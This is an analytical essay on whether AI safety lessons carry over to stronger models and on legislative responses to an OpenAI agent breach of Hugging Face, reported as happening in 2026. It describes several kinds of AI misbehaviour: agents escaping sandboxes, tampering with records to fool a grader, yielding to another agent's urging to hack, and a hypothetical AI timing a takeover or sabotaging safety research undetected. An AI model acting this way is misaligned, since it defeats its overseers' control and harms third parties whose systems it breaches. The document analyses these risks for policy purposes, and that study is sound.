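Lessons should carry over better if each generation of AI differs only a little from the one before. The safety plan in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al.) relies on the assumption that general abilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. If that holds, developers can test their safety methods on each generation and prepare for the abilities they expect next, for instance by strengthening their sandboxes before any model can copy itself out of one. They do not need a method that would work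 on an arbitrarily powerful AI.

The evidence for the assumption was good but not overwhelming when the paper came out in 2025. A search through the history of technology had found several sudden leaps, but few enough to suggest that one in AI was unlikely. Researchers could predict scores on broad AI benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computing power. Models sometimes made sudden gains on single tasks, but they almost never went from guessing to scoring above 90 per cent in one step.

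Under this plan, developers can cope with surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. The plan would break down if a new model could reliably do dangerous things that the previous one could not do at all, or if emergencies came so often that no company could afford to deal with them. It would also break down if a model suddenly improved at everything, because its remaining weaknesses would no longer limit the damage. A radically new way of building AI could cause any of these.

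Faster progress in calendar time would not violate the assumption if it came from a matching increase in research effort, such as AI doing the research. The paper predicts that developers will keep up by having AI do much of the safety research too. It leaves addressing the special dangers of superintelligence for later, partly because it predicts that automated researchers will have replaced human ones by then.

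Another of the paper's reasons for postponing a danger has already weakened. The paper set aside the risk that a model's aims might change as it learns during use, partly because AI systems were poor at this kind of learning. It mentioned a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI as a test of the skill and recommended watching for improvement. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 per cent on a harder version of the puzzles in May 2025. Later models have scored far higher. High scores do not show that a model's aims will drift, but developers can no longer cite poor performance on such puzzles as a reason to put off the question.

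Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes how developers might test each generation. They train a model and use many different methods to look for signs that it has the wrong aims. If they find any, they work out the approximate cause, return to an earlier stage of training, and try again. The essay compares the tests to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and acknowledges that the plan relies on trial and error.

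Repeating the tests makes them less trustworthy, because a model can pass either by being safe or by having faults that the tests miss. Suppose safe models always pass and the tests catch 95 per cent of unsafe ones. If half of all training runs produce a safe model, about 5 per cent of the models that pass will be unsafe. If only one run in ten does, a hundred runs will produce ten safe models that pass and four or five unsafe ones, so nearly a third of those that pass will be unsafe. Anthropic estimates that developers with several excellent and varied tests might repeat the process thousands of times, but that with only two or three tests a handful of repetitions could be too many. It expects the approach to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning.

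Gradual growth in ability also does not guarantee gradual change in behaviour. The AI described earlier waits until its chance of taking control is above 90 per cent. If that chance rises from 80 to 85 to 91 per cent over three models, developers who test the first two will see nothing alarming, but the third will try to take control, even though no ability has jumped.

This is why people who agree that progress is gradual can still disagree about the danger. A critic of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, suspected that the two sides really disagreed about whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. The post, a reply to Clara Collier's criticism of the book, grants that people might learn something useful from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but argues that they would still have to succeed on the first try with an AI capable of taking over.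 The philosopher William MacAskill, who has also criticized the book, denied believing that all will be well as long as AI abilities keep to their present trends, in the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Which lessons should last

The argument about Before and After concerns what an AI will choose to do when it has a real opportunity, so it casts doubt on some lessons more than others.

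| Subject of the lesson | Example from the 2026 failures | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| A model's motives | Training that sometimes rewarded cheating may have encouraged it | Stronger models respond to training as weaker ones did, even when they could get away with more |
| Containment | Agents used a shared software store to leave their sandboxes | Stronger models cannot find a way out that nobody has closed |
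| Organisations | Staff let a run continue after an alert | People still receive the alerts and decide what to do |

Lessons about motives are the most exposed, but bad news should carry over better than good news. If a way of training produces models that cheat, developers have reason to expect cheating from a stronger model trained in the same way. If a change to the training stops the cheating, they know only that it worked on models of that strength, under the conditions of the test. An incident supplies the bad news directly, while the remedy is usually good news of the less reliable kind. (Some faults do disappear with greater ability, such as mistakes a model makes because it has misunderstood its instructions.)

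Carlsmith is more hopeful that good behaviour in weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, he argued that AI systems already behave fairly well in many situations unlike those in their training. A program that recognises cats may work in a strange way and make errors no person would make, yet still be right about nearly every new photograph. Likewise, an AI might have learned something slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still act honestly whenever it matters. He thinks Soares and Yudkowsky too often conclude that an AI's motives will be catastrophic because they will be imperfect.

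His hope is mainly for AI of intermediate ability, which could help make its successors safe. It also depends on the AI not pretending to be well behaved, and the cat example involves no such deception. A mistake about a cat also does little harm, whereas a single mistake about whether to seize power might be decisive.

Lessons about containment can become outdated even when models do not get stronger. In July, for example, OpenAI's repair stopped working within two days. A more general precaution, such as keeping passwords where no agent can reach them, should last longer because it does not depend on predicting what route an agent will take. But there are fewer safe ways to test any precaution on more capable models. Carlsmith notes that a superhumanly persuasive AI might be dangerous even to talk to, and that one with superhuman hacking skills might be dangerous to run on ordinary computers.

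Containment also helps less with aligning the next generation of AI than good motives would. The DeepMind plan relies on each generation to help align its successor. A well-aligned model would try its best at this, but a badly motivated model behind strong controls might sabotage the research without its overseers being able to detect it, even if it did no direct harm.

Lessons about organisations have the best record of holding when the technology changes. Managers overrode engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch in 1986, and forty years later OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. The two technologies have almost nothing in common, so the fault presumably lies in how people behave under pressure to keep going. A stronger model would not remove that pressure and, if anything, would make it harder for a company to stop, because more money would be at stake.

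That durability has limits even while people remain in charge. Responding perfectly to alarms doesn't help a company if a stronger AI avoids setting them off. A lesson's details may also go out of date even if its principle still holds. OpenAI's new rule of pausing by default after a severe alert would still make sense with faster agents, but the 30 minutes it allows for ruling out a false alarm might be far too long.

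The more serious objection is that people may soon be doing little of the work. Christiano wrote in 2022 that AI's share of intellectual work could easily go from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years. If AI agents watch the alerts, check the code and train the next model, then whether anyone acts on a warning depends on the agents' motives. Even the most durable lessons, about acting on warnings, would then depend on lessons about AI motives, which are the least likely to hold for stronger systems.

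Kokotajlo suspects that AI workers would inherit many of their company's faults, including its optimism and secrecy. In July, an agent dropped its objection to hacking after another agent urged it to, which is a little evidence of something similar. Investigators of human organisations would recognise this behaviour, so their diagnosis may also apply to groups of AI agents, but their remedies are less likely to work. Companies protect employees who object by promising not to dismiss them, and nobody knows whether a similar promise would affect an AI agent.

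How long the organisational lessons last therefore depends on which jobs people hand over to AI. In several wargames that Kokotajlo describes, AI systems somewhat more capable than people told their company's chief executive that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The chief executives refused because a rival might get ahead. The players may have acted out what they already feared, so this is weak evidence about real companies. But in these scenarios AI does nearly all the research, and commercial pressure remains a problem because a person still decides whether to stop. Lessons about that pressure would stop applying only when companies handed over that decision too.

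## Whether incidents lead to new rules

OpenAI changed several of its own rules within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, including how long staff may wait before pausing a suspicious run. But a company can drop such rules just as quickly, and its competitors don't have to adopt them. Learning from incidents therefore depends largely on whether governments act afterward, and whether the rules they make address what went wrong.

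### How a disaster becomes a law

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or suggest worse harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The term covers an oil spill but not a slow rise in river pollution. His *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes what has to happen after such an event for policy to change. People pay attention, interested groups mobilise and argue over what to do, and legislators or agencies adopt one of the ideas, though the process can stop at any point.

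Rules adopted after a disaster have often been proposed before it. On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills since the 1970s, partly because members could not agree whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Less than seventeen months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act. It made shipowners liable for far more of the damage, required double hulls on new tankers and let states keep their stricter laws. These measures had all been under discussion for years, and the spill made it embarrassing to keep blocking them.

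Somebody also has to push for new rules. Seismologists and engineers press for stronger buildings between earthquakes, so they know what to ask for after one. Birkland found no comparable group for hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims.

A law can follow an incident quickly and still fail to address the cause. When TWA Flight 800 exploded in July 1996, many people suspected a bomb. By the end of August President Clinton had set up a commission on aviation safety and security under Vice-President Al Gore, and that autumn Congress paid for machines to find explosives in baggage. Fuel vapour had caused the explosion, and regulators did not issue the rule that dealt with it until 2008. The machines would not have saved Flight 800, though they were a reasonable purchase because bombs had destroyed airliners before.

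A useful test of any law that follows an incident is whether it would have changed the course of that incident. A law that fails this test may still do some good, but legislators may think they have dealt with the problem and move on.

### Responses to earlier AI incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied what people did after nearly a thousand AI failures. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm, or near harm, involving AI. Its founders modeled it on aviation's accident databases, but it has no investigators, and press reports rarely contain enough technical detail to help an engineer avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues therefore used the reports to study reactions instead.

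They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted all the incidents by the kind of victim and by who had built and who was using the system. Since 2023 the editors had been marking reports that contained a response, meaning an official public acknowledgement from an organisation responsible for the system. The researchers read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had at least one marked report. Then they grouped similar incidents and compared those that drew a response with those that did not.

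The database's editors had marked 163 reports as responses, but 97 per cent did not meet the database's own definition. Some described what victims, campaigners or politicians had done. Others contained remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained from the company, which often blamed a supplier or the user. Only five were official responses that an organisation had volunteered. Microsoft wrote one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and the operator of a security robot wrote another after the robot hit a toddler in a shopping centre. In these responses, the organisations promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

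Richards and colleagues found that incidents with an identifiable culprit led to a marked response less often than those without one. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a marked response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with a marked response. Four-fifths of these anonymous cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. The researchers suggest that victims who had no company to complain to turned to others, including lawmakers.

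Companies that faced consequences often did so under existing laws. Seven of the incidents with responses involved a company whose own system had harmed its users. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, partly through trading and data laws. Most of the other companies made only a minor response, such as issuing a statement or temporarily removing a feature. Detroit's police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

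These numbers are small, and they come from a collection that depends on what English-language journalists find newsworthy and what a few volunteers submit. We can't use them to estimate how often AI incidents in general lead to a response. A response can also be much less than a new rule.

One incident in the database helped produce new laws. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female students had circulated over the summer. The police had trouble investigating because they could not recover any of the images. Parents wrote to one another, held meetings and pressed the school to act, and the story spread to the national and then the foreign press. Francesca Mani, one of the students, campaigned for legislation. In April 2025 New Jersey made it a crime to create or share deceptive AI-generated media for unlawful purposes. A month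 later President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. As of August 2026, the act was the only enacted law in a selective tracker of federal AI bills kept by the law firm Steptoe (2026).

The campaign met nearly all the conditions in Birkland's account. Anyone could understand the harm, some victims were willing to speak in public, and the remedy needed no new technology. Members of both parties supported the federal bill, as did Meta and other large platforms. New rules would be harder to win after a company lost control of its AI agents, because the remedy is uncertain and the companies that would have to pay for it are powerful.

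### COVID-19 and research on dangerous viruses

Nate Soares has used the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that even an enormous disaster may not bring the right rules. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he recalled telling people in early 2021 to treat the government's response to the pandemic as a practice run for AI. His test was whether countries would ban gain-of-function research, experiments that make a virus more contagious or deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve. If they could not agree on a ban after a pandemic that had killed millions, he argued, they would not manage the much harder job of restraining AI.

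The argument for stricter rules does not depend on whether the virus came from a laboratory, which scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute. A laboratory origin would make the case obvious. But even if the virus came from animals, the pandemic showed how much damage a new respiratory virus can do, and so how much is at stake when a laboratory tries to make one spread more easily.

Some much smaller events had produced a faster response. American government laboratories had several accidents in 2014, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax. Nobody fell ill. That October the government stopped funding gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It resumed funding in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for the riskiest projects.

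After COVID-19 the rules stayed much the same for years. In 2022 a team at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original coronavirus and infected mice with the new virus. It killed 80 per cent of them, whereas the original strain killed all of them. The university and the National Institutes of Health then disagreed about whether the team should have consulted the agency beforehand. In May 2024 the US government issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy. The White House presented the order as protection against the kind of laboratory accident that it believed had probably caused the pandemic. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

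Soares's example is weaker than it was in 2022, because a pause did come. But the pause came more than five years after the pandemic began, and it falls far short of an international ban, since a later president can withdraw it and it mainly affects research funded by the American government.

The Covid-19 pandemic also led to one of the quickest technical responses in the history of medicine. Companies had vaccines in use within a year of the first cases, largely because scientists had spent many years developing the methods and governments were willing to pay. People who wanted tighter rules on virus research had proposals too, but they and their opponents could not agree on whether laboratories had anything to do with the pandemic. People who wanted rules for AI had an advantage in July 2026, since nobody disputed whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. They face stronger financial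 interests, though, because many companies earn a great deal from making AI more capable, while few earn anything from making viruses more dangerous.

### The laws that existed in July

When OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but none of these laws clearly required a report on this attack.

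California's SB 53 had been in force since January. It gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone gains unauthorised access to a model, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophic risk. (The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.) Nobody was hurt in July, so these three do not apply.

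The remaining form is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The July agents' tampering with their records might count, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue that the automatic marker they wanted to fool is not a control, or that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. California keeps such reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

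Another part of SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, may matter more. The framework must address the danger that models used only internally will get around the company's oversight. This requirement applies whether or not the company plans to release the model.

New York's RAISE Act sets a tighter deadline of 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027, so it imposed no duty in July.

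The EU's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, although until August 2026 the European Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of private data might count as a breach of this last kind. The Act does not cover most research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That probably excludes the research model behind most of the attack, but not necessarily GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

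Legislators had written these laws mainly with released products and very large disasters in mind. The attack began in an internal test and injured nobody, so much of the wording did not fit it.

More general laws may still apply. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Criminal charges would be difficult because criminal laws traditionally depend on proving what a human being intended, as the law professor Paul Ohm told senators.

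Before the attack, the federal government had also found a way to take models out of use. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. An export rule is a clumsy substitute for a safety law, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from running its own tests in the United States.

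### Bills that were ready before the attack

In July, Congress could build on earlier policy work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the weeks around the start of June as unusually active for AI safety policy. Illinois had passed a bill on frontier models, the most capable AI models. President Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, though Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it did not compel companies to share information about their newest models. On 4 June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would block state laws on AI development for three years.

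Later that month Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill devoted to reporting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). It would require some developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connected the two events in its headline, and the sponsors cited the attack. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, and the sponsors had written it with other dangers in mind.

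Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a bill that would require large AI companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. The companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a shutdown. A company that defied the order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

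Tom's Hardware concluded that a repeat of the July attack would apparently not trigger the bill's emergency power. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to expose a system's faults. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, while the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The attack was arguably not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", which seems a fair description of the hacking test they were taking.

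Removing the exclusion would not solve the larger problem with the bill. OpenAI could already have stopped its agents when staff let the run continue in June, and a better off switch would not have helped staff decide when to use it. An off-switch requirement could be valuable against an AI that resists removal, but it addresses a popular fear about AI more than the failure at OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on the same day, comes closer to addressing the cause. It keeps the parts of their June draft on frontier models. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if it did no harm, and the largest developers would need independent audits. If the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent risk of catastrophe, the Commerce Department could suspend a model, including one that a company used only internally.

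If the bill had been law in May, OpenAI would probably have had to report the first escape onto the internet. But to report it, the company would have had to recognise what was happening, and at the time it largely did not. The bill also gives officials no power to demand documents, so they would know only what the company chose to tell them.

The attack can explain little of what is in the FRONTIER Act, since most of the main ideas were already in the June draft. Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, is quoted in the announcement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte as crediting researchers, outside experts and civil society groups with improving that draft. The attack gave the bill a larger audience. Birkland would expect this pattern, but its drawback is that a proposal drafted before an incident cannot include what people learned from it.

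Some members later tried to add those lessons to the bill. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, asked for language on containing AI systems and for a September committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

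### What has changed by December

Other lawmakers wrote new bills. In early September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST, the federal standards agency, would write guidelines on securing AI agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) says Washington had been slow to respond to the attack. On 1 October, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack into other people's systems.

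One advantage of liability over a list of required precautions is that lawmakers do not have to predict the next kind of failure. Liability would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to build a better sandbox, whatever weakness the agents went on to find. But a company will be careful in proportion to the damages it expects to pay, and no court could collect them after a decisive failure.

Hawley also chaired a Senate hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, described the attack to the senators. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told them, "These are our warning shots." Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security firm Dragos, described a more ordinary case, in which an AI had directed an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico,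 and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

The senators disagreed mainly about China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from different parties, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. Liu also reports that Ohm suggested strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, where agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

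The White House preferred voluntary commitments to new rules. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. None of these measures would necessarily inform the public when something went wrong. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The only binding measure from that day reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) was an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI.

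| Measure | First text | Latest known status | If the July attack happened again |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | In a House committee in July | Might require a report, depending on which models officials designate |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 13 July 2026 | In a House committee in late November | Apparently exempt as a test |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June 2026 | New outline on 19 November, no new text by late November | Report due within 72 hours |
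| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Proposed | Guidelines on securing agents would exist |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | By 1 October 2026 | Introduced | Developer and operator could be liable |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Companies would rely on their own controls and audits |

No bill in the table had become law by the end of November. Any that fail to pass before 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu will be in a better position by then, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post. He still hopes to pass the kill-switch bill before the present Congress ends.

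Information Age reported in November that Australia's government was planning tougher rules after an OpenAI agent breached its Medicare portal.

In Birkland's terms, the attack had drawn attention and proposals were ready, but no coalition had agreed on one. Part of the difficulty is whether federal law should override stricter state laws, a question that also held up oil-spill legislation for years. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress had passed it in that form, the attack would have led to a new federal duty and the loss of existing state ones. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Lieu also opposes a federal limit on how strict states can be, and is drafting a testing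 and disclosure bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) noted in September that states had meanwhile continued to act.

### Whether to count on a warning shot

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She argues that people who want such limits should not rely on a warning shot to win the argument. In her view, only people who already have some idea of the danger will recognize an event as a warning, and everyone else will see a software fault or a careless company. Campaigners therefore have to explain the danger to the public beforehand, rather than wait for a disaster to make that easier.

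Frequent incidents may make new rules less likely. Birkland's focusing events are rare, and an event that happens every month stops being news. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them into emergency vehicles, and class these among the typical cases where users have little power to hold the company to account. If AI agents keep breaking out of tests without hurting anyone, lawmakers may get used to it, as NASA got used to foam breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank, even as the agents become more capable.

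The history of nuclear power is more encouraging. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, countries on both sides of the Cold War had adopted two treaties, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the country affected. They could do this because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency's staff knew both the technology and how to draft a treaty. In 1989, plant operators also founded an international association, which took much of its method from the one American companies had created after the earlier, smaller accident at Three Mile Island.

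But those two treaties dealt with Soviet secrecy and the need for help, which were the easiest matters to agree on. Countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The negotiators also had a much simpler problem to explain than AI campaigners do, because people across Europe could measure the fallout in their own countries.

Elmore and those who trust prepared institutions both want people to do the work before a disaster, and disagree mainly about which work matters most. The American evidence so far favors Elmore. Draft bills were ready in July, members of both parties supported them, and OpenAI itself called the attack a major warning shot, but four months later Congress had passed none of them. Better drafting would not have settled whether senators feared Chinese competition more than another escape, though it could have fixed the kill-switch bill, which did not cover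 the attack its sponsors cited.

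## Whether reform can finish before takeoff does

Four months without a new law is normal for Congress. Whether that pace is too slow depends on how long people have before a failure they cannot correct.

Let L be the time people need to complete a learning loop, in which they detect a failure, investigate it, enact a rule and put it into practice. Let the window W be the time from the first failure they could learn from to the first decisive one. They can complete W/L loops, rounded down because a rule protects nobody until it takes effect. The second Boeing 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first, while Boeing was still working on the repair, so no loop had been completed.

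### How long a loop takes

The attack on Hugging Face provides dates for the first two stages. OpenAI traces the trouble to 8 May 2026, four days before the first note, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not reach some files it needed and tried to trick the shared software store into fetching them from the internet. The attempt failed, and the alert that exposed the problem came 72 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and METR published its findings 36 days after that.

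OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. That makes a loop of 78 days, and detection took 72 of them. (OpenAI had finished an even shorter loop with its repair of 5 and 6 July, but the agents were back on the internet two days later. Completing a loop doesn't guarantee that the remedy works.)

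A law takes much longer. If Congress had started work the day METR's report came out and took seventeen months, about as long as it took after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the law would pass in January 2028. If companies then had a year to comply, it would take effect in January 2029, about 2.7 years after the first episode. This estimate is optimistic, because Congress had been arguing about oil spills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the law it then passed gave the owners of some older tankers until 2015 to stop using them.

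| Window (W) | OpenAI's emergency measures (L = 78 days) | A law at Exxon Valdez speed (L = 2.7 years) | The fuel-tank reform after Flight 800 (L = 21 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 loops | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years | 14 loops | 1 | 0 |
| 10 years | 46 loops | 3 | 0 |

In the table, each loop starts when the last one ends. In practice, people can work on several failures at once, and some of the bills before Congress in July were older than the attack. But trial and error has to happen in order, because nobody can correct a bad rule until they have seen it fail. With a three-year window, Congress would have time to attempt one law but not to revise it.

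The window for reform closes when people can no longer correct the problem. That moment may also be hard to notice, because it could come months before any obvious disaster.

### How quickly the risk could grow

The number of failures people can learn from also depends on chance. Suppose survivable failures come to light at an average rate of s a year, and decisive ones happen at an average rate of d. If the rates are steady and the failures independent, the chance that the next failure is decisive is d/(s + d), and people will see an average of s/d survivable failures before a decisive one.

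Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If there are six survivable failures and 0.01 decisive failures a year, the next visible failure has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being decisive, and people can expect to see 600 survivable failures before a decisive one. If the decisive rate rises to one a year, the chance is 14 per cent. If AI systems also become better at hiding, so that only one survivable failure a year comes to light, the chance is 50 per cent. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean that the next visible failure is more likely to be decisive.

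The decisive rate probably won't stay steady while AI becomes more capable. If it starts at h a year and grows at a continuous rate g, the chance of a decisive failure by time t is

P(t) = 1 − exp(−h(e^(gt) − 1)/g).

The expression h(e^(gt) − 1)/g adds up the risk over time, and the rest of the formula turns that total into a probability. This table starts from h = 0.01, again only as an illustration.

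| Growth of the yearly rate | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Doubles every year | 1.4% | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| Grows tenfold every year | 3.8% | 35% | 98.7% |

After one year, people could hardly tell from experience which row described their situation, because nothing decisive would have happened in about 99 per cent of cases if the rate had doubled and in 96 per cent if it had grown tenfold. The difference between the rows would be very large two years later.

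For a law that takes 2.7 years to finish, the same formula gives about an 8 per cent chance that a decisive failure comes first if the rate doubles every year, and an 89 per cent chance if it grows tenfold each year. Finishing the law a year sooner would lower these figures to 3 and 19 per cent. Most of the risk falls in the last year of delay because the rate grows so quickly.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

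Economists have asked how fast a society should adopt a technology while it is still finding out whether the technology is dangerous. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that have switched would then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities. Society learns simply by waiting, because a disaster seems less likely the longer none occurs.

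In this model, a sector should switch to the new technology when its extra output is worth more than the expected damage from being stuck with it in a disaster. The least dangerous sectors go first, and adoption starts slowly and speeds up later. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, half the sectors could not switch back, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

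Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging, and it also makes the distant future so productive that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Private companies would adopt the technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough.

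These results do not transfer easily to a takeoff. The model requires the new technology's growth rate to be lower than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4 per cent in the example. In the model, the economy also survives a disaster, and many sectors go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman mention a model by the economist Charles Jones that allows for human extinction. In Jones's model, the best choice depends heavily on how much people dislike risk, but people do not learn about the danger over time.

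Years without a disaster may also be weak evidence of safety. On Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, twenty such years would reduce the estimated probability of disaster from 20 to about 8 per cent. That reduction is reasonable if a coming disaster is equally likely to arrive in any year, but much less so if the risk grows tenfold a year or if AI systems are waiting until they are strong enough to succeed.

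In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects that this case for delay depends on people being able to learn about harms without using the technology, which he calls "lab learning". If some harms appear only when people use AI, people learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and wider use reveals them sooner.

His model has two periods. AI brings a benefit B in each period, but with probability p it also does damage D, which is larger than B. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the second period. If they can withdraw AI after discovering that it is harmful, full use in the first period is worth

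B − pD + δ(1 − p)B.

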